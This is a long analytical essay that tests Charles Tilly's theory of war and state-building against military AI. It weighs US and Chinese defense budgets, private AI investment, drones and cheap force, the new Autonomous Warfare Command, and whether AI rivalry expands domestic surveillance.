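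States without nuclear weapons have some protection too, because other governments now generally uphold existing borders, as they did for weak African states after independence.

The political scientist John Mueller disputes in *Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* how much the bomb contributed to peace among the great powers. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who had lived through it would contemplate another. If he is right, the pressure on states is still weaker than it was in 1700, but for a different reason.

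States seldom die, but their governments may still feel unsafe. They can lose territory, allies or trade routes, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that attempts at conquest continue. Officials might also come to believe that AI could find an opponent's nuclear submarines or disable its command systems. In that case, falling behind in AI would again threaten a state's survival.

Outside protection can also change which parts of a state grow. Tilly observed that when a foreign power supplies a country's weapons and guarantees its borders, the army can overshadow every other organization in the country. The country's rulers never had to make the concessions that European kings made to get money and soldiers. A government that imports its military AI from the United States or China might likewise gain stronger security forces without better tax offices.

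The evidence suggests that rivalry short of war puts some pressure on states, but much less than early modern war did. Its effects should therefore appear in specialized offices before they appear in general taxation, if they reach taxation at all.

### Four predictions and what would refute them

Because Tilly's rules hold only if other things are equal, it is easy to fit almost any outcome to them afterwards. Each prediction therefore needs an observation that would count against it.

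Tilly's theory predicts that if military AI becomes expensive enough to strain budgets, governments will raise taxes to pay for it, and the taxes will stay up even if the rivalry eases. Governments may borrow at first and raise taxes later to repay the loans, so a delay would not refute the theory. But it would count against the theory if military AI took a large share of public spending for ten years and tax revenue did not rise as a share of national income. Ten years is an arbitrary limit, but without one, borrowing could always explain why taxes had not risen. If military AI stays cheap, the theory gives no reason to expect new taxes.

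Surveillance should grow where the state needs something that other people control. In early modern Europe that was mostly harvests, trade and young men. For AI it is engineers, data and compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models). The theory predicts closer monitoring of AI companies and their suppliers. It predicts closer monitoring of the whole population only if the military effort also requires ordinary people's money, data or service, or if rulers face rivals at home. If governments watch their citizens much more closely but learn little about who owns compute and how they use it, military rivalry is probably not the cause.

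The theory also predicts that governments will become better able to regulate frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A new law is weak evidence of this. An office with its own engineers, a legal right to inspect models and a record of overruling companies would be much stronger evidence. But rivalry could have the opposite effect, since a government afraid of falling behind may remove rules that slow its companies. The prediction fails if the most threatened states end up with the weakest oversight.

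Tilly's theory predicts that as armies come to depend on private AI, governments will acquire their own compute and staff, or the legal power to command the companies. The prediction extends a pattern from his later history of European armies. From about 1400 to 1700, which he called the phase of brokerage, rulers relied on military contractors and independent financiers. From about 1700 to 1850, the phase of nationalization, states absorbed armed forces and tax collection into their own administrations. Because brokerage lasted some three centuries, a few years of contracting is too short a period to test the prediction. It would count against the theory if a military depended more and more on developers while its own expertise shrank, and still could not make a company comply after a serious dispute.

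### Other reasons governments might grow

A government could gain the same powers for reasons that have little to do with military rivalry. It might want to help its companies compete, fear its own population, or find that monitoring has become cheap. These explanations predict growth at different times, in different places, and in different government offices.

| Explanation | When growth should come | Where it should be largest | Which offices should grow |
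|---|---|---|---|
| Military rivalry | After a rival's military advance or an international crisis | States with strong armed rivals and no dependable ally | Defense procurement, export control, security agencies that inspect developers |
| Commercial policy | After foreign companies take the lead in a market | States with an AI industry to build or protect | Research funders, investment agencies, trade and industry ministries |
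| Fear of domestic unrest | After protests, riots or disputed elections | States whose rulers feel insecure at home | Police, domestic intelligence, censorship |
| Cheap monitoring | When capable products become affordable | Any state that can buy them, threatened or not | Tax, welfare, border and police offices, often without more staff |

Military and commercial motives are the hardest to separate. A ban on exporting advanced chips can both weaken a rival's army and protect a domestic industry. If officials block sales to a rival's military but allow profitable civilian sales, security is probably the main motive. A ban that costs domestic chipmakers a lot of money also suggests a security motive.

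The fear of unrest has some support in Tilly's essay. He traced unusually elaborate policing and surveillance to states that put more effort into subduing rivals at home than into war, with the Papal States as his extreme example. A large surveillance apparatus can therefore indicate that a government's main opponents are internal.

Cheap monitoring breaks the link Tilly drew between how much a state activity costs and how much organization it leaves behind. If software lets a tax office check twice as many returns with half the staff, the state has gained capacity while its bureaucracy has shrunk. Counting officials would miss this gain, and measuring only what the office can do would wrongly credit the gain to military rivalry instead of to the software. The most informative comparison is therefore between countries that can buy the same technology but face very different threats.

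### Four countries and "sovereign AI"

Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, applied state-formation theory to sovereign AI in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. Sovereign AI is a country's ability to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and companies. In Wang's account, political leaders who perceive a foreign competitor in AI agree to invest in the state, and the stronger state makes them more inclined to compete.

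Wang treats war in Tilly's theory as one form of outside pressure, which can also be economic or technological. This makes the framework easier to apply to countries that face no military threat. But the study therefore cannot distinguish military rivalry from commercial policy, since either would confirm the framework.

Wang used official statements made since 2017 to measure what leaders believed, and policy documents, national AI strategies, and new institutions and programs as evidence of state building. Wang then rated each country on four capacities.

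| Capacity | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive: directing industry and agencies by non-market means | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Extractive: mobilizing capital, data and other resources | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Delivery: coordinating organizations and providing research and education | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
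| Informational: collecting and analyzing data for policy | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Wang concludes that states build more when their leaders perceive a sharper rivalry. American officials, who had called China a strategic competitor since 2017, restricted exports of advanced chips and AI models. Singapore's leaders described AI as a matter of national survival and set up a National AI Office. France wanted independence from both American and Chinese technology but named no opponent, and it took more restrained measures. Brazil, which had no significant regional or global rival, acted late and mostly through existing regulators and programs.

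The American export controls are the best evidence for military rivalry, because they imposed costs on trade to hold back a particular opponent. The comparison as a whole is much weaker evidence. Wang chose four countries that had all increased their capacity, following a method that looks for a common cause behind a shared outcome. The study included no country where leaders saw intense rivalry and the state did not grow, so it could hardly have shown that rivalry fails to build states. Brazil's smaller response offers some variation, but Brazil also had less money and a weaker technology sector than the other three. The study also leaves out China, the main rival in the American case.

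The ratings also fit the other explanations. Brazil scores as high as the United States on informational capacity despite facing far less pressure, but Wang notes that this capacity takes relatively few resources to build, which could explain Brazil's score. The timing is ambiguous too. American policy activity increased sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, with nine orders, plans and acts at ministerial level or above in 2023 alone. By then, the official rivalry with China was at least five years old. France, Brazil and Singapore also revised their strategies in 2023 or 2024. A technology that reached all four countries at once explains this better than their very different military threats, although the technology may also have raised the stakes of existing rivalries.

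Much of the evidence consists of plans and announcements. Singapore's extractive rating, for example, rests partly on a financing target of about $10 billion. France's network of AI research institutes is temporary, so Wang marks down the country's delivery capacity. By Tilly's standard, a program matters if its staff, budget and powers outlast political attention, and most of these programs are too new to judge.

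The least supported rating is the "very strong" for American extraction. It relies on Stargate, a data-center project worth up to $500 billion that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced in 2025. Wang calls it state-led extraction that companies carry out. But in Tilly's theory, extraction means the state acquires resources, and Stargate's investors are putting private money into facilities that private companies will control. Without Stargate, Wang's evidence for American extraction is mainly federal research programs, and Wang concedes that the government's direct extraction from society "remains limited."

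## What military AI costs and who pays for it

In Tilly's account, rulers built tax offices because war cost more than they could pay. Military AI can have the same effect only if it is expensive and governments have to raise the money from their own populations. So far military AI takes up a small part of the US defense budget, and American technology companies are investing about nine times as much in AI as the Pentagon has requested for it.

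### One percent or four?

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst who once headed the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, estimated in October 2025 that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. According to the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, the administration requested $1.01 trillion for national defense in fiscal year 2026, so 1 percent would be about $10 billion. Scharre gave his estimate in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez to argue that the United States and China are not in an arms race. He thinks they are competing over whose military can make better use of the technology.

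For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $1.45 trillion for defense. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, counts $58.5 billion of this for AI and for joint command and control, the systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. That is 4 percent of the total, but the share depends heavily on what counts as AI.

| What counts as military AI | Requested for 2027 | Share of the request |
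|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure and two smaller AI programs | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| The same, plus the Drone Dominance program | $112.1 billion | 7.7% |
| The same, plus other autonomous and remotely operated systems | $132.7 billion | 9.2% |

The AI programs in the first row and the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance come from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The last row adds $20.6 billion from the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Much of the drone money would buy airframes, logistics and defenses against enemy drones, so 4 percent is the better estimate for AI. Even that is high for a single year, because the largest item, $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, is meant to last several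 years.

The military buys its AI chips piecemeal, in unconnected clusters. It would use the $46 billion to build regional computing centers, many of them government-owned, and portable centers for the field. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* puts the request for supercomputers and the facilities to run them at close to $30 billion. The infrastructure program is new. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that its procurement line had no funding in either of the two previous years.

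Congress seems unlikely to provide most of this money. The whole $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Republicans to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve a budget bill by simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes the full request as a long shot. After the November midterm elections, McDougall judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option (*Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026).

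Without the package, the request for AI and joint command and control falls to at most $12.5 billion out of $1.1 trillion, or 1.1 percent. Scharre's estimate would still be about right.

The Senate's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular annual budget, but little of it is for drones. The bill adds $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous systems group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee justifies moving the money by arguing that military improvements need steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve them. The move also matters for the ratchet effect, because a one-time payment does much less than an annual one to raise the minimum for later budgets.

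China publishes no total for military AI. Its official defense budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion), up 7 percent, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). Actual spending is probably higher. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites a 2025 Pentagon estimate that it exceeds the official budget by 32 to 63 percent, which would mean roughly $365 billion to $450 billion for 2026. If AI took 1 to 4 percent of that, as in the United States, China would be spending about $4 billion to $18 billion on it, but there is no good evidence that the two countries' shares are similar.

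Researchers have only partial evidence of military AI spending. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) describes a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the military wants to buy, but they leave out classified programs. Any claim that China spends more or less than the United States on military AI is therefore a guess.

### Most of the money is private

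In the spring of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet expected to invest up to $725 billion that year, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). Ehsan's *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026) reports that Amazon spent $44.2 billion in the first three months. That is almost as much as the Pentagon requested for its entire AI infrastructure program.

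Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about 75 percent of capital spending by these four companies and Oracle goes to AI. That share of $725 billion is about $544 billion. The federal government has recently borrowed about a quarter of what it spends, so taxes cover about three quarters of the public part.

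| | Congress passes the full request | The $350 billion package fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Private investment in AI | $544 billion | $544 billion |
| Public share of the total | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Share paid from taxes | 7.3% | 1.7% |

These figures are rough because they compare a fiscal year with an earlier calendar year, omit research funded by civilian agencies, and include data centers that the companies are building abroad. Most of the private investment also serves civilian customers, and no one knows how much of it the military could use in a crisis. If only a quarter of that investment had military value, taxes would still fund less than a quarter of the total in the first case and about 6 percent in the second.

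The companies' money is also limited. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft planned to spend 61 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and S&P Global (2026) reports that capital spending is growing faster than their revenue, which pushes them to borrow. Francis I also borrowed to compete, but he had to repay the merchants of Paris out of taxes, while the companies will have to repay their lenders out of sales.

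Military AI is also very small relative to the economy. The Senate committee puts its $1.07 trillion defense bill at 3.22 percent of gross domestic product, which implies an economy of about $33 trillion. The full AI request would be less than 0.2 percent of that. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose by 9 percent of national income, about fifty times the AI request's share. Tilly's theory does not predict new taxes for spending as small as the AI request, so their absence is not evidence against it.

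The whole defense budget is a better test, because the request would raise it by about 42 percent. That budget is under fiscal pressure, much of it from munitions and recent military operations. Rogers said Venezuela and Iran had created a hole in the budget. So far, Congress has responded by resisting the increase, and McDougall reports that the likely next chairman of Rogers's committee is considering a cap of $1 trillion.

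Congress has made private investment cheaper through a July 2025 tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI servers, in the year they start using it. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of equipment saves $21 billion in taxes that year, although its later deductions are smaller. The government is therefore postponing taxes on the companies building computing capacity, whereas in Tilly's sequence the ruler taxes merchants to pay for armaments.

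### Loans, shares and federal land

Governments can also obtain resources without raising taxes. The 2025 tax law gave the Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon's internal investment bank, $200 billion in lending authority. The office needs an appropriation only for the expected cost of its loans, mainly from defaults, rather than for the full amount it lends. The Department of War requested $20 billion for this purpose in 2027. If that sum supported the full $200 billion, taxpayers would initially put up 10 cents for each dollar of loans.

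A purchase guarantee works in a similar way. If the government promises to buy a factory's output, a company can borrow to build the factory. The promise costs the government little if private customers buy the goods first. The department requested $23.6 billion for purchase commitments, loans and other agreements under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. These agreements would cover goods including microelectronics, batteries and missile parts.

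In August 2025 the federal government also became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, taking a stake of about 10 percent that it paid for mostly with grants it had already promised the company. The Pentagon now wants $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in AI hardware. After the first year, the fund would be financed by its returns and by sales of government assets. On a very small scale, this would revive the old English idea that a ruler should live off his own property in peacetime.

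The US government also raises money through export licenses. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there in return for 25 percent. Denmark similarly charged a valuable trade at a single checkpoint when it collected customs at the entrance to the Baltic, but it could do so without arming a rival. The United States receives this money only if Chinese companies get the chips, so extraction here works against war making.

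In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private data centers and the power plants to supply them. The government contributes in kind by providing the land, and it sometimes speeds up permits, while companies pay for construction.

All of these methods require some expertise, because officials have to judge whether a borrower will repay, what a company is worth, and how many chips it has sold. The Pentagon requested $189 million for an Economic Defense Unit to coordinate such deals. But officials do not have to find out what millions of people earn and own. Broad taxation was so important to the growth of states because it required that ability. Dividends and shares of export revenue are rents, and Jüde's study of insurgencies found that movements living on rents had little need to develop lasting institutions. The American government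 already has such institutions, so its rents are more likely to slow their growth than to prevent it.

### Is this Genoa's path?

On Tilly's capital-intensive path, rulers with few officials relied on merchants who had money and ships. Tilly quotes the historian Jan de Vries: "Behind every successful dynasty stood an array of opulent banking families." Genoa relied heavily on private warships. Its admiral Andrea Doria hired out his own galleys, first to Francis I and then, from 1528, to Francis's enemy, the emperor Charles V.

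The Pentagon's use of commercial AI resembles the hiring of galleys, because private owners pay for an expensive asset and a government pays for access to it. The Dutch Republic is a weaker comparison. Its merchants were rich and politically powerful, but its people also paid high taxes, so a state can take the capital-intensive path and still tax its people heavily.

Unlike Genoa, the United States has a large population, a permanent army and an income tax that reaches nearly every worker. In Tilly's classification it counts as capitalized coercion, the combination of private wealth and state force that produced Europe's most powerful states. It has adopted a capital-intensive method for one new military technology, AI. The comparison with Genoa would be much closer if AI became the main basis of military power.

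Tilly also offers a way to judge whom such a government serves. Frederic Lane had described how a government would behave if its citizens, a monarch or its own managers in effect owned it, and Tilly added a dominant class as a fourth possible owner. A government controlled by such a class would shape its protection to serve the class's economic interests, while an autonomous one would mostly enlarge itself, with little regard for merchants' profits. The American evidence is mixed. Export controls cost chipmakers a great deal in lost sales, which suggests autonomy, but the later deals restored some of those sales. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also gave executives of two suppliers a say in the military's priorities by naming Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril among the directors of Project Meridian, which will advise on the technologies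 the military needs to master.

China relies more on state direction. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou) describes how Beijing has encouraged the armed forces and state-owned weapons conglomerates to work more closely with civilian companies. Beijing also promised more state investment in AI in its 2026 budget, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. Private companies build many of China's leading models too, but the government owns the main weapons manufacturers and can put more pressure on the private companies, so China is closer to capitalized coercion than to Genoa.

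China's main problem in AI is a shortage of advanced chips, which more tax revenue would not solve. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so rivalry is likely to push China to build chip factories and train engineers before it pushes the government to raise taxes.

### Does AI make force cheaper?

The discussion so far is based on the assumption that military power will remain expensive. If AI makes it cheap, small states and armed groups could challenge large states without first building tax systems, and the advantage that large states had in Europe would shrink.

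Lane explained that advantage by economies of scale. He thought producing violence on a large scale cost less per person protected. For example, a wall around a square town one kilometer across is 4 kilometers long and protects 1 square kilometer. A wall around a square ten times as wide is 40 kilometers long and protects 100 square kilometers, so each square kilometer needs a tenth as much wall. Lane also thought competition made protection more expensive, which is unusual for a business. Two armed protectors in the same territory must defend against each other as well as outsiders, and their customers pay for both defenses. A single protector can undercut them, so the business tends toward monopoly.

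Richard Bean added that larger forces are harder to command, which limits this process. A state's size then depends on whether the savings from scale outweigh the difficulty of control.

The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* argues that cheap drones with AI are reversing Lane's economies of scale. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used cargo trucks to smuggle drones deep into Russia, where they struck strategic bombers. Its engineers had trained the drones to find a bomber's weakest points using photographs of one in a museum. Twelve days later, Israel used small drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites before its air force attacked. A large territory once protected targets far from the border, but it did not protect them in either case. The essay predicts that armed groups will use the same methods to attack power stations and water supplies, and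 that weak states will lose control of territory to warlords or security companies. It also predicts that stronger states will respond with much closer surveillance.

But states carried out both attacks. Israel and Ukraine had intelligence services that could choose targets, smuggle equipment and run agents for months. The attacks show that cheap weapons can do enormous damage, but they offer little evidence about whether a small group could organize such an operation. The essay also acknowledges that the Ukrainian strike did not change the war of attrition at the front.

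Scharre gives a similar example at sea. Ukraine used explosive drone boats worth a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions, and largely neutralized the Black Sea Fleet. He agrees that cheap drones benefit smaller forces relatively more, but observes that they also seem to have made the front in Ukraine more static, because neither side can gather troops for an assault unseen. Such weapons could help a small state avoid conquest without helping it conquer anyone else. That would further weaken the process by which war once removed unprepared states.

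The argument that AI makes force cheap is more convincing in cyberspace. Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest there, because cyberattacks do not depend on the transport and supplies that slow physical warfare. Malware already copies itself between computers, but people still have to rewrite it once defenders learn to block it. Scharre asks whether future malware could adapt on its own. If it could, a small group could keep up an attack that now needs a team of programmers.

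Suppose an AI model could break into a poorly defended company network for $200 in computing costs. Even if better defenses made the attack a hundred times more expensive, a small criminal group could easily afford the $20,000.

A state's most useful response to attacks this cheap may be to make companies and public agencies secure their own networks. That requires regulators and inspectors but little additional revenue.

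### What still favors large states

An attack that cost $200 would still depend on a model that cost far more to build. The developer pays for the research, chips and training once, and each further use is cheap. This is an economy of scale like the one Lane described, except that the company benefits from it first. A criminal who rents or steals access also benefits, without paying the initial cost, until the developer cuts off that access. The developer can't cut off access to an open model, which anyone can download. Whether cheap cyberattacks weaken large states therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.

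Defense is also expensive. The Pentagon's request includes $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the Army, or about $4.3 million each. The larger THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles, cost about $12.8 million each. If an attacker's drone costs $50,000, firing one Patriot interceptor at it costs the defender about 85 times as much. The department is looking for cheaper methods, but it requested $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites against drones, or nearly $58 million per site.

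Cheap weapons can favor large states when defending against them is expensive. Tilly rejected Bean's claim that cannon created large states, but he conceded that new fortifications against cannon favored governments with a larger tax base. Drones could have the same effect, because a rich state can protect its main bases and power stations while a poor one has to leave most of them exposed.

Using drones in large numbers also costs much more than the drones themselves. Of the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, only $16.9 billion, less than a third, would buy unmanned systems and encourage companies to make more. Another $13.5 billion would pay for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of containers. Software that lets the machines work together would cost $4.5 billion, and training and personnel $4.3 billion. An armed group can avoid most of these costs for a single attack, but it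 has to pay for something similar to fight for months.

AI might even remove the limit that Bean identified. Scharre explains that armies have squads, platoons and companies largely because no human commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually. Software might coordinate 10,000 drones directly. Scharre expects such swarms to emerge only over the next several decades, and most drones in Ukraine in late 2025 were remotely controlled and did not coordinate with each other. If swarms work, larger forces will become easier to command, and the state that can afford the most drones will gain the most.

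### When more revenue would help

In Gennaioli and Voth's model, the threat of war leads rulers to build tax systems only if extra revenue greatly improves their chance of winning. Private investment and cheap weapons affect whether this condition holds.

The model leaves out private capital, but it is easy to add. In the earlier example, two identical rulers faced a 40 percent chance of a war in which money matters a great deal (λ = 5), and each built a tax system that yielded 120, compared with 100 in peacetime. Suppose each army can also use private computing capacity worth as much as the government's revenue, at no cost to the treasury. An extra unit of revenue then improves the odds only half as much, because it adds to a pool twice as large. Its value in war falls from 3 to 1.75, and each ruler builds a tax system that yields only 95. Resources still matter as much to the outcome of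 the war, but the threat of war now slightly discourages taxation.

This result assumes that governments can use private systems freely and that the winner captures only the loser's tax revenue. If companies charged high prices or refused to cooperate, public money would matter more. Still, the result shows that an expensive arms race need not build a fiscal state, because whether it does depends on how much difference the government's own money makes.

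Cheap weapons lower λ. If a cheap cyberattack or a few drone boats can give the poorer side a reasonable chance of winning, additional revenue does less to protect a ruler and more to make the country an attractive target. This seems true of sabotage and theft, where the attacker doesn't need to hold anything afterwards. Money still appears to matter a great deal for defending a whole country or sustaining a long campaign. These inferences rest on prices, which are a weak guide to who would win a war, but they suggest that raids will do little to encourage taxation. Air defense and mass production could do more, since governments have to pay for most of both themselves.

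### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The clearest effect on the American state so far is a set of new military organizations. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026), it would also have "service-like authorities," which would let it buy equipment as well as use it.

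Under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon plans to nominate a four-star commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7, 2027, and to have the command in initial operation by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

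The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army with longbows defeated French knights in expensive armor. Hegseth compared the longbows to cheap drones. Vincent points out that France won the war, in about 1453. By then, Charles VII had made a major tax permanent and created a standing army, so the war as a whole supports Tilly's theory better than it supports the idea that cheap weapons win wars.

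*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Each military department is introducing new job specialties so that people can make a career in autonomous systems.

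What Tilly called organizational residue is beginning to appear before Congress has approved most of the money. The career paths may matter more than the headquarters, because a later defense secretary could merge or close a command fairly easily, but officers who have spent a decade in robotics would have good reason to defend its budget and staff. If Congress funds the program only once, or not at all, the offices could remain small or take people from existing units, and the state as a whole would gain little.

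The new organizations also belong almost entirely to war making. In Tilly's scheme, extraction leaves behind fiscal offices and accounting systems, but there is little sign that military AI has strengthened these. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon failed its ninth audit in November 2026 and does not expect to pass one until 2028.

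## Does rivalry over AI expand surveillance of the population?

Tilly traced surveillance to rulers' efforts to subdue rivals at home and collect taxes and supplies for war. Policing was most elaborate where rulers focused far more on internal control than on war, as in the Papal States. Subduing internal enemies did not always expand policing, though. In Spain, centuries of it mainly enlarged the royal court and the law courts.

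On this account, a foreign rival increases surveillance only if the government responds by searching its own population for enemies or resources. Rivalry over AI might lead officials to look harder for spies and smugglers, collect personal data for military systems, or pass military tools on to the police. AI also makes it much easier to analyze data that governments already hold, but that would tempt a government to expand surveillance even if it had no foreign rival.

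### Registers, passports and telegrams

The wars of the twentieth century gave governments reasons to identify whole populations. Britain compiled a national register in August 1915 to find out how many men it could call up, and introduced conscription the following January. It let the register lapse after the war. In September 1939 it registered everyone again and issued identity cards, which it also used to run rationing. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. The appeal judges upheld his conviction but criticized the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in February 1952, more than six years after the war ended. The National Health Service kept the register as its central patient register.

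Before 1914, people could cross most of western Europe without a passport. The warring governments introduced passport controls to catch spies and to stop men of military age from leaving. They described the controls as temporary, but at a League of Nations conference in 1920 they agreed on a standard passport instead of abolishing passports.

Britain wanted soldiers, and the passport controls served partly to keep them in the country. Both therefore fit Tilly's account of extraction, but they came from wars that mobilized whole populations. American signals intelligence after 1945 is a closer precedent for rivalry over AI, because it grew during a long rivalry without a direct war. Military censors had read international telegrams during the Second World War. In August 1945 the Army asked the three main cable companies to keep supplying copies, and the arrangement lasted until 1975. By then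 the National Security Agency, which President Truman set up in 1952 to intercept foreign communications, was selecting about 150,000 telegrams a month for its analysts. Its watch lists included some American civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. After Senate investigators exposed the program, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 to put such spying under court supervision.

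In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall explain in general terms how methods a government uses abroad come to be used on its own population. A government that occupies or fights in another country faces few legal limits there, so its staff can experiment. They learn new skills, get used to applying them, and bring these skills and habits to police forces and agencies at home. The equipment also becomes cheaper and easier to get. One of Coyne and Hall's main examples is Ralph Van Deman, an army officer who kept intelligence files on Filipinos during the American occupation and in 1917 built up an army intelligence service that watched Americans.

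Coyne and Hall chose cases in which the methods returned home, so their book cannot show how often this happens. Van Deman's career suggests that experience abroad was not enough to bring them back. He had his skills for more than a decade before the First World War gave the government a reason to use them at home.

### The search for spies and smugglers

The United States looks for foreign spies partly through Section 702 of FISA, which lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court approves the program once a year but not each target. The HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Democrats on the House intelligence committee, lists spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers among the targets. The agencies also collect messages between targets and Americans, which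 the FBI can search without a warrant.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, up 42 percent from 246,073 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Over the same period, FBI searches for Americans' data fell by 94 percent, from 119,383 to 7,413.

These searches fell because the FBI tightened its approval rules after its staff repeatedly broke them, and Congress wrote the approval procedures into law in 2024. If rivalry with China were pushing the government to watch its own citizens, the searches should have increased. They did rise by about a third between 2024 and 2025, but from a very low base. The count also leaves out any analysis that does not begin with an American's name or other identifier, and AI makes that kind of analysis much easier.

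Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and has set a new one at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Before the latest deadline, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted President Trump crediting Section 702 with military success in Venezuela and Iran, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that its loss would weaken American forces. Congress still let it expire on June 12, 2026, although Trump's party controlled both chambers.

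The lapse is a weaker test than it seems, because collection did not stop. The court approved its last set of certifications on March 17, 2026, and they remain valid for a year, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants tighter limits. Senior Democrats, including Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, have also joined the effort to restore the law, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hope to use the annual defense bill to do so, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program.

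The courts are another obstacle to expanding surveillance. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that the government generally needs a warrant to search this data for information about an American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case is on appeal. This record fits fairly well with Friedberg's argument that Americans' suspicion of state power limits how much a foreign threat can expand it.

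Efforts to stop technology smuggling mostly target companies that make, sell or use advanced chips. The individuals they target are mostly people with ties to the rival country. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated scientists over their links to Chinese institutions. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields." The next month, the State Department told all student visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, though the administration had other reasons for that rule, including campus protests over Gaza. These measures are intrusive, but they are much narrower than surveillance of the whole population.

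In China, the search for foreign agents extends further into ordinary life. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers any documents or data related to national security and interests, and it lets officers inspect a suspect's electronic devices. The Ministry of State Security also asks the public to report suspected spies. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) describes the ministry's warnings that AI could be used for espionage against China. The ministry also worries that someone could use AI to produce persuasive, human-sounding commentary cheaply enough to threaten the Communist Party's rule.

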